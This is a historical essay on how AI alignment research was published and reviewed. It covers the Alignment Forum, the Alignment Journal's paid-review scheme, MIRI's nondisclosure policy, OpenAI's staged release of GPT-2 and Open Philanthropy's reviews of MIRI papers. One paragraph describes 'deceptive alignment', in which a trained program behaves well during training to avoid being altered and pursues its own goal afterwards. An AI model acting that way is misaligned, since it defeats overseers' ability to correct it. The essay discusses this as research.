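"Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, began appearing on the day the Forum launched. It is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Most of the mathematical theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, knows which buttons are available and cannot be damaged by anything on the screen. A robot, like a person, is inside the world it has to understand and smaller than that world. It can change its own workings, and its parts may conflict.

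One of their examples shows the difficulty. An agent can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the 5 gives it 5 dollars and taking the 10 gives it nothing, so it takes the 5. The claim about the 10 is then true in the logician's sense, because "if I take the 10, then..." cannot be false when the agent does not take it, and the agent has reasoned validly to a foolish choice. A player outside the game avoids the problem because its own decision is not one of the facts it has to prove.

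Garrabrant and Demski illustrated "Embedded Agency" with cartoons and posted it in instalments, a format that conference referees would have been unlikely to accept. Readers commented on each part as it came out, and the combined text appeared on arXiv in February 2019. Like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the series mostly sets out problems, so referees would have had few results to check.

Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors posted "Risks from Learned Optimization" in five parts on the Forum from the end of May 2019 and put the whole paper on arXiv in early June. They describe training as a search that tries many versions of a program and keeps those that score well on some goal. The resulting program may itself work by searching for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal need not be the one the trainers had in mind. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for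 leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

If the program's goal agrees with the trainers' goal in every training example, nobody will notice the difference until conditions change. Hubinger and his co-authors called the task of making the two goals match "inner alignment". They also described a worse case, "deceptive alignment", in which a program understands that its trainers will alter it if it misbehaves, so it behaves well during training and pursues its own goal afterwards.

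Many experts read the paper before it was published. The acknowledgements list more than a dozen people, including Christiano, Shah and Jan Leike of DeepMind. The authors had chosen these readers, and most came from the safety community. After publication, anyone could add objections in the comments. Neither the early readers nor the commenters could establish whether trained programs would really behave as the paper described, because it contained no experiments.

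Evidence on the simpler case came three years later, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues published "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" at ICML in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Forum readers had helped to sharpen the question, and researchers then answered part of it in a refereed paper.

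### Attempts at formal review

From December 2019 the LessWrong team ran a yearly review of posts that were at least a year old. Users nominated posts, wrote reviews of them and then voted. Each voter had a fixed number of points, and each extra vote for the same post used more points than the last, which discouraged voters from putting all their points into one post. In the first round only established users with high karma scores could vote. The team printed a selection of the winners as a set of books. The opening posts of "Embedded Agency" and "Risks from Learned Optimization" both ranked among the best of their years.

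The delay let voters judge which ideas had lasted, but it also meant that a review came too late to stop other people from building on a mistake. One participant in the 2023 argument thought that detailed checking was most useful soon after a post appeared, and that broad judgments were better after about two years.

The yearly review covered all of LessWrong, and some people wanted a separate one for alignment research. A comment beginning *It's possible the Alignment Review might include things not published on the Alignment Forum* warned that a ranked list could become a ranking by prestige, with serious consequences for the researchers on it. The commenter preferred a survey with qualitative questions, and random order for any list that was necessary.

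In 2021 Adam Shimi, Collman and Perret began *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, a series of full reviews of individual posts, to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. The first two reviews covered posts whose authors wanted one. A reader urged them always to ask permission, arguing that public criticism is more painful than a private referee's report because the author's friends will read it. The reader added that some accomplished researchers already avoided posting for fear of losing reputation, and that highly visible reviews might discourage people from sharing the unfinished ideas the Forum existed to collect. One of the reviewers answered that people who publish on an open research forum should value careful criticism, but agreed that authors deserved notice.

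In *Review AI Alignment posts*, the LessWrong team asked everyone who had called for better reviewing to try it on alignment posts from 2021. Shah, whom the post named as one of those people, expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements and thought they would need better judgment than the authors to improve matters. Another participant objected that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from the authors, which is the usual reason for getting a second reader. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

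A participant who helped run the Forum admitted having neglected its design for some time and said things were not working that well. Another proposed a funded journal that would pay for thorough reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two. This person doubted the claim that alignment researchers already got enough feedback from their peers. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes work to use, so authors will tend to ask for too little of it. A third opposed a separate journal because it would divide readers' attention, and preferred to pay for reviews on the Forum itself.

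### The Alignment Journal

The idea of a paid journal became a project in 2026, when Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a refereed journal for alignment research. According to the first announcement, the Alignment Journal was meant for work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a score on a standard test. Theoretical work on agents, like that on MIRI's old forum, often fits this description.

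*An alignment journal: features and policies*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, criticises the existing venues. It says that machine learning conferences have rushed reviewers and favour short-term performance, and that journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. By its account, online publication is extremely fast and a few papers get deep scrutiny, but feedback is very uneven and anything outside the most popular work often lacks expert review. This contradicts the Forum founders' claim about comprehensive review. The post comes from the same community, and Christiano sits on the journal's advisory board.

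The editors think careful reading is scarce because nobody rewards it, so they plan to pay reviewers. One possible scale they gave was 100 dollars plus 20 dollars a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would also get 100 dollars for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and 300 dollars for writing the published summary.

| For a 20-page paper | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
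|---|---|---|
| Base and pages | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

They considered roughly 3,000 dollars a paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs 50,000 dollars or more to produce. They also warned that reviewers might quarrel over who deserved the bonus, editors might favour friends, and universities might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket donors' money. Some government scientists and foreign students may not be allowed to accept payment.

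The other novelty is a "reviewer abstract", now called a review summary. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs on what the paper does, its weaknesses and who should read it, and the journal prints them beside the authors' abstract. Reviewers stay anonymous during review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default once it accepts a paper. Authors who cannot agree to the wording may withdraw the paper, which gives them some power to soften criticism.

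The organisers had tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. They offered 200 dollars for a useful review, 400 for an excellent one and 100 more for the abstract, at an average cost of about 850 dollars a paper. The first reports came promptly, but later replies were slow. The trial is weak evidence of the effect of money, because the conference also set deadlines and the organisers had not yet paid anyone when they reported on it.

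One paper, by Demski, was about a decision theory that grew out of discussions on LessWrong. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann signed its reviewer abstract, which gave outsiders more information than a karma score could. He explained the two main theorems and praised the attempt to define a fair decision problem, but warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

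By September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors, and most of its first-year funding had come from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel, and scope* requires a paper to be correct, to add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment. The editors reject research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have needed one to be accepted. They also say they are unlikely for now to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, which covers most of what fairness researchers do.

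The journal requires authors to first post a preprint on arXiv or a similar archive, but it makes an exception for surveys because arXiv now requires proof of peer review before accepting them. The journal also lets authors and reviewers use AI tools freely, whereas FAccT forbids AI-written text.

The founders want to reach readers beyond their own community but have had trouble writing for them. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, the LessWrong copy of the first announcement, a reader said that the text took the site's worldview for granted and might put off other academics. One of the organisers replied that this reflected the way they tended to talk more than a choice of audience, and promised to use more conventional language.

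The organisers had first hoped to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. They began inviting selected authors in September, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026, *The Alignment Journal*) opened the journal to everyone on 22 October. Its website then listed four papers under review, two of which did not yet have a reviewer. Three of the nine reviewer places were filled, and visitors could volunteer for the other six. The editors hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of receiving them.

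## Withholding results: MIRI's 2018 policy and OpenAI's staged release

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private. The Alignment Forum had opened less than four weeks earlier, and two MIRI researchers had written one of its opening series. In February 2019, OpenAI described a new language model, GPT-2, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Both organisations worried that publication could do harm, though OpenAI was withholding a working program rather than ideas.

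### What MIRI decided

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, set out the policy in the post *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, to which several colleagues contributed. MIRI had previously shared most of its research unless someone saw a reason not to. Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, most results discovered at MIRI would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

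The rule still let MIRI describe its research in general terms. Soares withheld the technical details but told readers that MIRI was looking for a new foundation for optimization, the search for settings that make a program perform well. Most current AI systems rely on gradient descent, which adjusts a program's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The finished program may work well without anyone understanding how, and MIRI wanted a method whose products people could understand from the start. Soares also named the three people whose ideas had started the work (himself, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein) and mentioned that the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

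Unlike a journal or laboratory that delays a result until a known date, MIRI also set no date for publishing, and some results might never appear. Soares still expected useful findings to eventually reach the people who build AI, and he left open the option of sharing a result with only a few trusted groups. In its 2019 staged release, OpenAI published a description and a small version of its model first and larger versions later, whereas MIRI offered no partial version of its new research.

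Some of MIRI's older work stayed public. Its newsletter that month listed several new posts on decision theory, the complete "Embedded Agency" series and a set of exercises on the mathematics behind it (MIRI, 2018). *2020 updates and strategy* (MIRI, 2020) listed more than a dozen public write-ups from that year, including "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent without assuming in advance where it ends and its surroundings begin, and "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers. One paper came out in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers could not use it to guess how the private work was going.

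### Deconfusion and the reasons for privacy

MIRI's reasons depend on an unusual idea of what research is for. Soares called the institute's aim "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that eight is zero. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused.

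Georg Cantor and others later worked out definitions that removed the puzzle. In Cantor's theory, two collections have the same size if someone can pair off their members. Adding eight items to an endless list does not prevent such a pairing, and subtracting one infinity from another has no single answer. By the age of twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity, though he was nowhere near Cantor's equal, because teachers can pass on clear concepts once somebody has found them.

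Soares believed that researchers, himself included, were still confused about what it meant to "aim" a powerful AI system at a goal. He thought MIRI's research was, at best, like the work of the physicist Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism by intuition but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell condensed Faraday's work into a few equations that any physicist could learn. Soares saw little point in pressing MIRI's research on people before somebody had condensed it.

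He summarised the case for the policy in five points:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
- Half-confused ideas would not be of much use to a wider audience.
- Researchers would reach important insights sooner if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to outsiders.
- An insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about that.
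- A researcher could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers later, before any public release. Even a worry that turned out to be silly would then do less damage.

Soares compared two kinds of mathematics to explain why MIRI could not sort safe ideas from dangerous ones in advance. Computers round numbers, and the small errors build up during long calculations. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, so the user knows that the true answer lies between them. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but researchers relied on it to invent the methods that can. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, the institute ought to spread them as widely as possible. If they were more like probability theory,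 publishing them might bring dangerous AI closer, and it might take years to learn which kind they were.

Soares also reported that MIRI's researchers had been shying away from promising ideas because they had not yet worked out where the ideas might lead. The institute had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

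### Objections and costs

Bensinger (2018), a MIRI employee, linked to the announcement on LessWrong the same day in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Most commenters sympathised with the policy, though several pointed to drawbacks it would have for people outside MIRI.

A group in a hurry should choose whichever method is faster, and publishing would be faster if outsiders could find mistakes or solve part of the problem. Whether urgency favours privacy therefore depends on how much outsiders could contribute and how much they would distract the group.

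Soares had some evidence that unfinished ideas helped few people. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and readers' comments to him often showed that they had misunderstood why MIRI wrote its papers. But the few people who already shared MIRI's interests had the most to lose from secrecy. A doctoral student working on AI systems that avoid side effects and accept correction commented that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another reader said that people who might join MIRI in five years were preparing by reading its work, and that those who had followed it for years would arrive already thinking along the right lines.

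The comparison with Faraday also counts against secrecy, because Faraday published his work. The *Philosophical Transactions* printed his reports on electricity from the 1830s on, and he collected them in three volumes. Maxwell studied them before he wrote his equations. Faraday's private laboratory diary did not appear in print until the 1930s. If he had kept his unfinished ideas to himself, Maxwell would have had nothing to condense. Soares could reply that Faraday had less reason to fear what his readers might build.

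MIRI was small and explaining research takes time, but researchers can save that time without keeping secrets by posting rough notes instead of papers. The reader who raised the problem of newcomers suggested this, arguing that dedicated people would read even rough scraps. MIRI was already telling its researchers to worry less about wide appeal in their public work. Keeping work private saves more time than posting rough notes only if having an audience slows researchers down. Soares thought it did, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own.

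Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, found the point about concentration convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years of isolated work in the 1940s had taught him to think without deferring to a consensus. Isolation also led Grothendieck to repeat existing work. He spent much of those years developing a general theory of length, area and volume, then learned when he reached Paris that Henri Lebesgue had already published such a theory more than 40 years earlier. Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an institute that wanted only to make progress on its own research.

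MIRI feared that its ideas would help AI developers, but it also believed that almost nobody would find them useful. Soares answered that an idea with no present use might become useful in five or ten years. He conceded that the danger was smaller if very capable AI was close, because a new theory would not have time to change how people built it. Later events support that concession. Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. It now seemed more plausible to them that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI could not have known this in 2018, and the precaution might still have been reasonable given what it knew then.

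The evidence that people think better in private was MIRI researchers' accounts of their own experience at the closed retreats. Soares offered no measure of what they produced there. A reader familiar with biosecurity said that field had the same problem, because specialists avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks for fear of giving attackers ideas. He agreed that separating what one thinks from what one says "imposes a real cost". His comment supports the claim that this separation is harmful more than it supports MIRI's policy as the solution. The retreats had already given researchers somewhere private to think before MIRI made privacy the rule for most of its results.

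The comments on the announcement also show the kind of feedback MIRI was giving up. One reader noticed that Soares used "optimization" in two senses, finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and argued that the two had little in common. Another doubted the aim of the new research. He thought any program that recognises cats would be very complicated, whatever method produced it, although it might be possible to divide the complexity into pieces a person could follow. He had to guess what MIRI was trying, so his criticism could only be general.

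Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, help outside researchers less, get less feedback, find it harder to raise money, and face the social and practical difficulties of keeping secrets. He promised to work on recruitment, was not very worried about helping outside researchers less, and expected the other drawbacks to apply in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier, but by 2018 it needed donors less urgently and thought other organisations were better placed to do outreach.

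Recruitment and fundraising went better than Nate Soares had feared. By December 2019 MIRI had eight more research staff than two years earlier; its goal had been about ten. In 2020 it received about 6.4 million dollars, over two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and it did not run another public fundraiser until 2025. An institute with one large, well-informed funder can keep its results secret more easily than one that depends on many small donors, who can judge it only by what it publishes. Nobody outside MIRI can estimate how much the loss of feedback harmed its research.

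### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the private research but disappointment with its concrete results. In the 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also moved too slowly, given how soon they expected very capable AI to arrive. Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others began new experiments.

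Soares did not name secrecy as a cause of the failure, and the research might well have failed in public too, since a small team was trying to replace the basic method of modern AI against a deadline. But he thought a flaw in the theory was one possible cause, and outside readers are good at finding such flaws. A few outside researchers might have seen in a month what took MIRI's staff, who had similar tastes and had learned from one another, three years to see. They might equally have misunderstood the project and wasted everyone's time, as Soares had predicted.

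Secrecy also limited what others could learn from the project's failure. Soares described it in a few paragraphs, without enough detail to show which approaches to avoid, so another group could spend years on the same idea. MIRI's leaders may have thought the details worth protecting because they still saw some hope in the theory, but they no longer expected to finish the work in time to matter.

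In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a personal opinion that the institute's private research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the public Agent Foundations programme, which included "Embedded Agency", a great success and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. An employee is not a neutral judge, and the programmes differed in more than secrecy, since Agent Foundations started earlier and had more modest aims. Still, its influence did depend on publication, which let other researchers read its ideas and take them up.

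### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for new plans, supporting smaller research projects and publishing long discussions with other researchers about why it was so pessimistic. In the 2024 update Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. It doubted that technical work would succeed in time, and the public had shown more interest in its warnings than it expected. A 2023 article by Yudkowsky had been the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

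This reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares wrote that it was not trying to influence anyone and would leave persuasion to others. At least one of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run and that solid technical arguments would do more than public appeals to convince officials and AI companies.

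A reader asked Bourgon how publishing MIRI's main views on LessWrong, instead of in refereed journals or the press, would help it persuade decision-makers. Someone answered that forum posts are much quicker to publish and reach decision-makers surprisingly often. Another reader replied that this was a drawback if the posts were wrong, because random people on the internet had judged them instead of specialists. MIRI had also held its views for decades, which gave it plenty of time to write for journals.

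MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, according to the newsletter *MIRI updates*. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller for general readers. Duleba, a former manager of MIRI's communications team, said in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that the institute had never stopped technical alignment research but that this research was now a much smaller part of its work.

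MIRI now intends most of its work for as many readers as possible. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI's governance researchers had six papers accepted for a workshop at ICML. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists papers on detecting secret AI training during an international pause and on stopping information from leaking out of data centres. These subjects suit publication because governments need to read treaty proposals before they can adopt them.

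Some donors still object to the earlier secrecy. One commenter on the 2025 fundraiser asked for a list of outputs and costs over several years, and suggested that MIRI could at least give the hours spent on projects too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that critics overrated the role of secrecy, and that MIRI withheld full lists mainly because it wanted freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one.

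By January 2023, the worry about private research had spread beyond MIRI. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?*, a question posted that month on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that MIRI had kept its results private for four years and that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work. It raised the concern that independent researchers might no longer know enough to do useful research, and suggested that laboratories could let outsiders see private work under confidentiality agreements without hiring them.

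### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its Charter of 9 April 2018, it said that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter did not specify what kind of result OpenAI would withhold, who would decide or how an outsider could object.

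The first prominent test came ten months later with GPT-2, a program that OpenAI had trained on about 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening, GPT-2 continued it one word at a time, sometimes for several convincing paragraphs. In the best-known sample, the researchers supplied two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the program completed the news story, with quotations from an invented biologist. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

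OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in a post called "Better Language Models and Their Implications". It published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but not the full model, the training data or the training code. It listed four ways in which people might misuse the full model:

- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating others online;
- producing abusive or fake posts for social media in bulk;
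- producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or bank details.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. In May it described its plan as a staged release, which would give people time to study each version and consider its effects before the next one appeared. It also planned to share larger versions privately with researchers studying misuse, bias or detection.

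| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper; no training data or training code |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes, to help researchers learn to detect it |
| 20 August | 774 million | Six-month report and a model contract for sharing unreleased versions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection program and final findings |

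OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and consulted outside specialists. In their six-month report, "Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models", OpenAI and its partners found people discussing misuse but no evidence that anyone had carried it out. In November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence is more informative about amateurs than about governments, which would not discuss their plans on a public forum.

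The partners' experiments gave more reason for concern. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72 per cent said an article by GPT-2 was credible, against 83 per cent for a real one from *The New York Times*. People rated the full model's output 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, so releasing the full model added little risk of this kind. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists.

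OpenAI's detection program identified text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time. A program that accurate can still be wrong about most of the text it flags if machine-written text is rare. If 100 of a website's 10,000 comments are by a machine, and a program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 comments that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged comments are then by people. OpenAI advised users to combine the program with other evidence, such as when and how an account posted.

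### Criticism of the staged release

Many machine learning researchers objected immediately. Anima Anandkumar, of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing scientists who wanted to reproduce its results. Reporters had received the news in advance, and some had tried the full model, which most researchers could not do. Headlines soon described the model as too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

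Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote on his blog that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, and that any of dozens of laboratories might have done the same within a month or two. If he was right, withholding it could achieve very little. Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 with Photoshop in an open letter in the online magazine *The Gradient*. He argued that people had learned to distrust photographs because they knew anyone could alter them, and that they would learn to distrust text too if the tool was public.

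Events partly supported Lipton. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own version of the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, partly because he did not want to weaken the idea that researchers should sometimes hold back. His version was also much weaker than OpenAI's. In August, two days after OpenAI's six-month report, two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as OpenAI's full model. They had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. By then OpenAI had heard from more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

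The staged release kept the full model from casual users for nine months, but it could not have stopped a government or a well-funded company. Whether the delay prevented any harm is unclear. The lack of misuse fits both OpenAI's view that caution gave people time to prepare and the critics' view that the model had never been very dangerous. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model on the first day. The delay did lead to the experiments on credibility and detection, though most of them could have been done on a private version with an earlier release date.

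Supporters of caution thought the precedent mattered more than the model, because a laboratory that had practised withholding something fairly harmless would be better prepared for something worse. In early 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute argued that the case for withholding research depends on whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the maker can send every user a fix. Nobody can send a similar fix to millions of readers who believe convincing fake text, so computer security's habit of disclosure may not suit AI.

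Fairness researchers also complained that OpenAI's warnings focused on malicious use and gave less attention to harm from the model's ordinary behaviour. In 2019, Emily Sheng and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a smaller public version openings such as "The woman worked as". Its continuations favoured some groups over others, with more demeaning jobs for women and Black people. The researchers could run this study because OpenAI had released some of the GPT-2 models.

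The withheld training data hindered this kind of research more than the withheld model. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to, and it published a list of the most common websites but not the pages themselves. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", at the FAccT conference in 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues pointed out that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. They also cited a finding, absent from OpenAI's 2019 post, that the data included 63,000 documents from Reddit forums the site had banned or restricted.

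OpenAI went on to publish less. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no information about the model's size, training data or training method, and cited competition as well as safety. The Charter had given only safety as a reason for publishing less, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason contributed. OpenAI did not release the parameters of another large language model until August 2025.

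Leahy's later career shows how unsettled opinion was among people who took the risks seriously. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that reproduced large language models and released them openly. In 2022 he started Conjecture, a London AI safety company that adopted nondisclosure by default.

### Disclosure in fairness research

Fairness researchers usually pressed for more disclosure. They studied systems that companies and agencies were already using, so secrecy mostly protected the people whose conduct was in question. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's "Gender Shades", published at the first FAT* conference in 2018, named the companies it tested. It found that commercial programs misjudged the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

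Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. The three companies named in the original study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that disclosure helped, although the researchers had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, and the three named companies might have improved their software anyway. It is still better evidence for disclosing results than either MIRI or OpenAI had for withholding them.

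Other researchers wanted companies to disclose routinely, before an auditor found anything. In March 2018 Gebru and six colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", in which the makers of a dataset would say why and how they had collected it, whether the people in it had consented, and what it should not be used for. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, appeared at FAT* in January 2019. A model card is a short document that gives a program's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. OpenAI later published one for GPT-2 and credited the paper. In the card, OpenAI warned that the model could not distinguish fact from fiction and advised against using it with the public before checking for bias.

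Even these proposals allowed some secrecy. Mitchell and her colleagues accepted that a company might be unable to describe training data that was proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. The FAT* rules on sharing data and code made similar exceptions, and auditors sometimes notified companies before publishing.

Fairness researchers also withdrew material that was already public. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for training image programs. At the 2020 FAT* conference, a team that included some of its creators reported that they had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people offensive or otherwise unsuitable. They proposed removing about 600,000 pictures to protect the people in the photographs and others like them.

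In June 2020 more than 1,000 researchers and others signed an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish a forthcoming paper that claimed to predict criminality from a photograph of a face. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar work. Springer Nature said that the paper had already failed peer review. OpenAI had feared that GPT-2 would work well enough for criminals to use, but the signatories thought the face program could not work, because criminal records reflect whom the police arrest. They feared that a peer-reviewed paper would persuade the police to use it.

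## How outsiders judged the work

The researchers who wrote to Springer Nature in 2020 feared that police forces would trust a peer-reviewed paper they could not judge. Most readers of research are in the same position. A donor may be unable to follow a proof about programs that rewrite themselves, and a city council cannot easily rerun a test of face-reading software. Work is credible to such readers when they have good reason to trust it without checking it.

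Credibility is different from correctness. Outsiders have no reason to believe a sound proof that nobody competent has read, and referees approved many papers that used ProPublica's flawed COMPAS files. Credibility is also different from fame. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attracted many citations, but citations measure fame better than quality.

Three cases from 2016 to 2020 are documented well enough to show what information outsiders had when they judged the work. A funder commissioned reviews of MIRI's research, a philosophy journal rejected a theory from MIRI, and Amazon disputed an audit of its software.

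### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers found

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and could not tell how good MIRI's research was. MIRI worked outside universities on problems that belonged to no established field, so qualified judges were hard to find.

Open Philanthropy therefore arranged its own refereeing. MIRI picked five recent results, and Open Philanthropy recruited eight outside specialists, seven of them computer science professors and the other a graduate student. It also used four technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two colleagues that year. The specialists judged whether a result was sound, new and difficult, and the advisers judged whether it would help make AI safe. One result, on logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano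 and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it.

Open Philanthropy released nine of the reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016). The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version has to check its own successor in the same way, so each version must rely on proofs made in a logical system much like its own. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logical system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around the obstacle by starting from a stronger assumption than the program needs. The assumption gets slightly weaker with each version, so a stronger starting assumption allows more generations.

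The researchers built their method into HOL, a logical language used by proof-checking software. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and found the paper "exceptionally well-written". But nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. The two advisers who reviewed the work respected it but doubted its relevance, because they did not expect advanced AI to reason mainly by proving theorems. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, and the other thought it less promising.

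"Inductive Coherence" dealt with uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows the digit of π at position 10^100, but the definition of π determines it, so ordinary probability theory requires the chance that it is a 7 to be either 0 or 1. A sensible person would say 1 in 10. MIRI's researchers set out conditions that such estimates should meet as a computer spends longer on them, and gave a procedure that meets those conditions. One outside reviewer saw no reason to care about those particular conditions and pointed out that the procedure's running time grows double-exponentially. If stage *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) operations, stage 5 takes about 4 billion, and stage 10 takes more operations than there are atoms in the visible universe. The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new procedure gave better estimates than older ones.

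In the third paper, Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor imagined a forecaster who predicts the results of long computations and learns the answers only much later. They described a method that eventually predicts as well as the best possible adviser, if such an adviser is among those the forecaster listens to. Both outside reviewers thought this a small result. One wrote that a competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. One knew of no other research on unlimited delays, while the other named earlier papers whose results already allowed for them.

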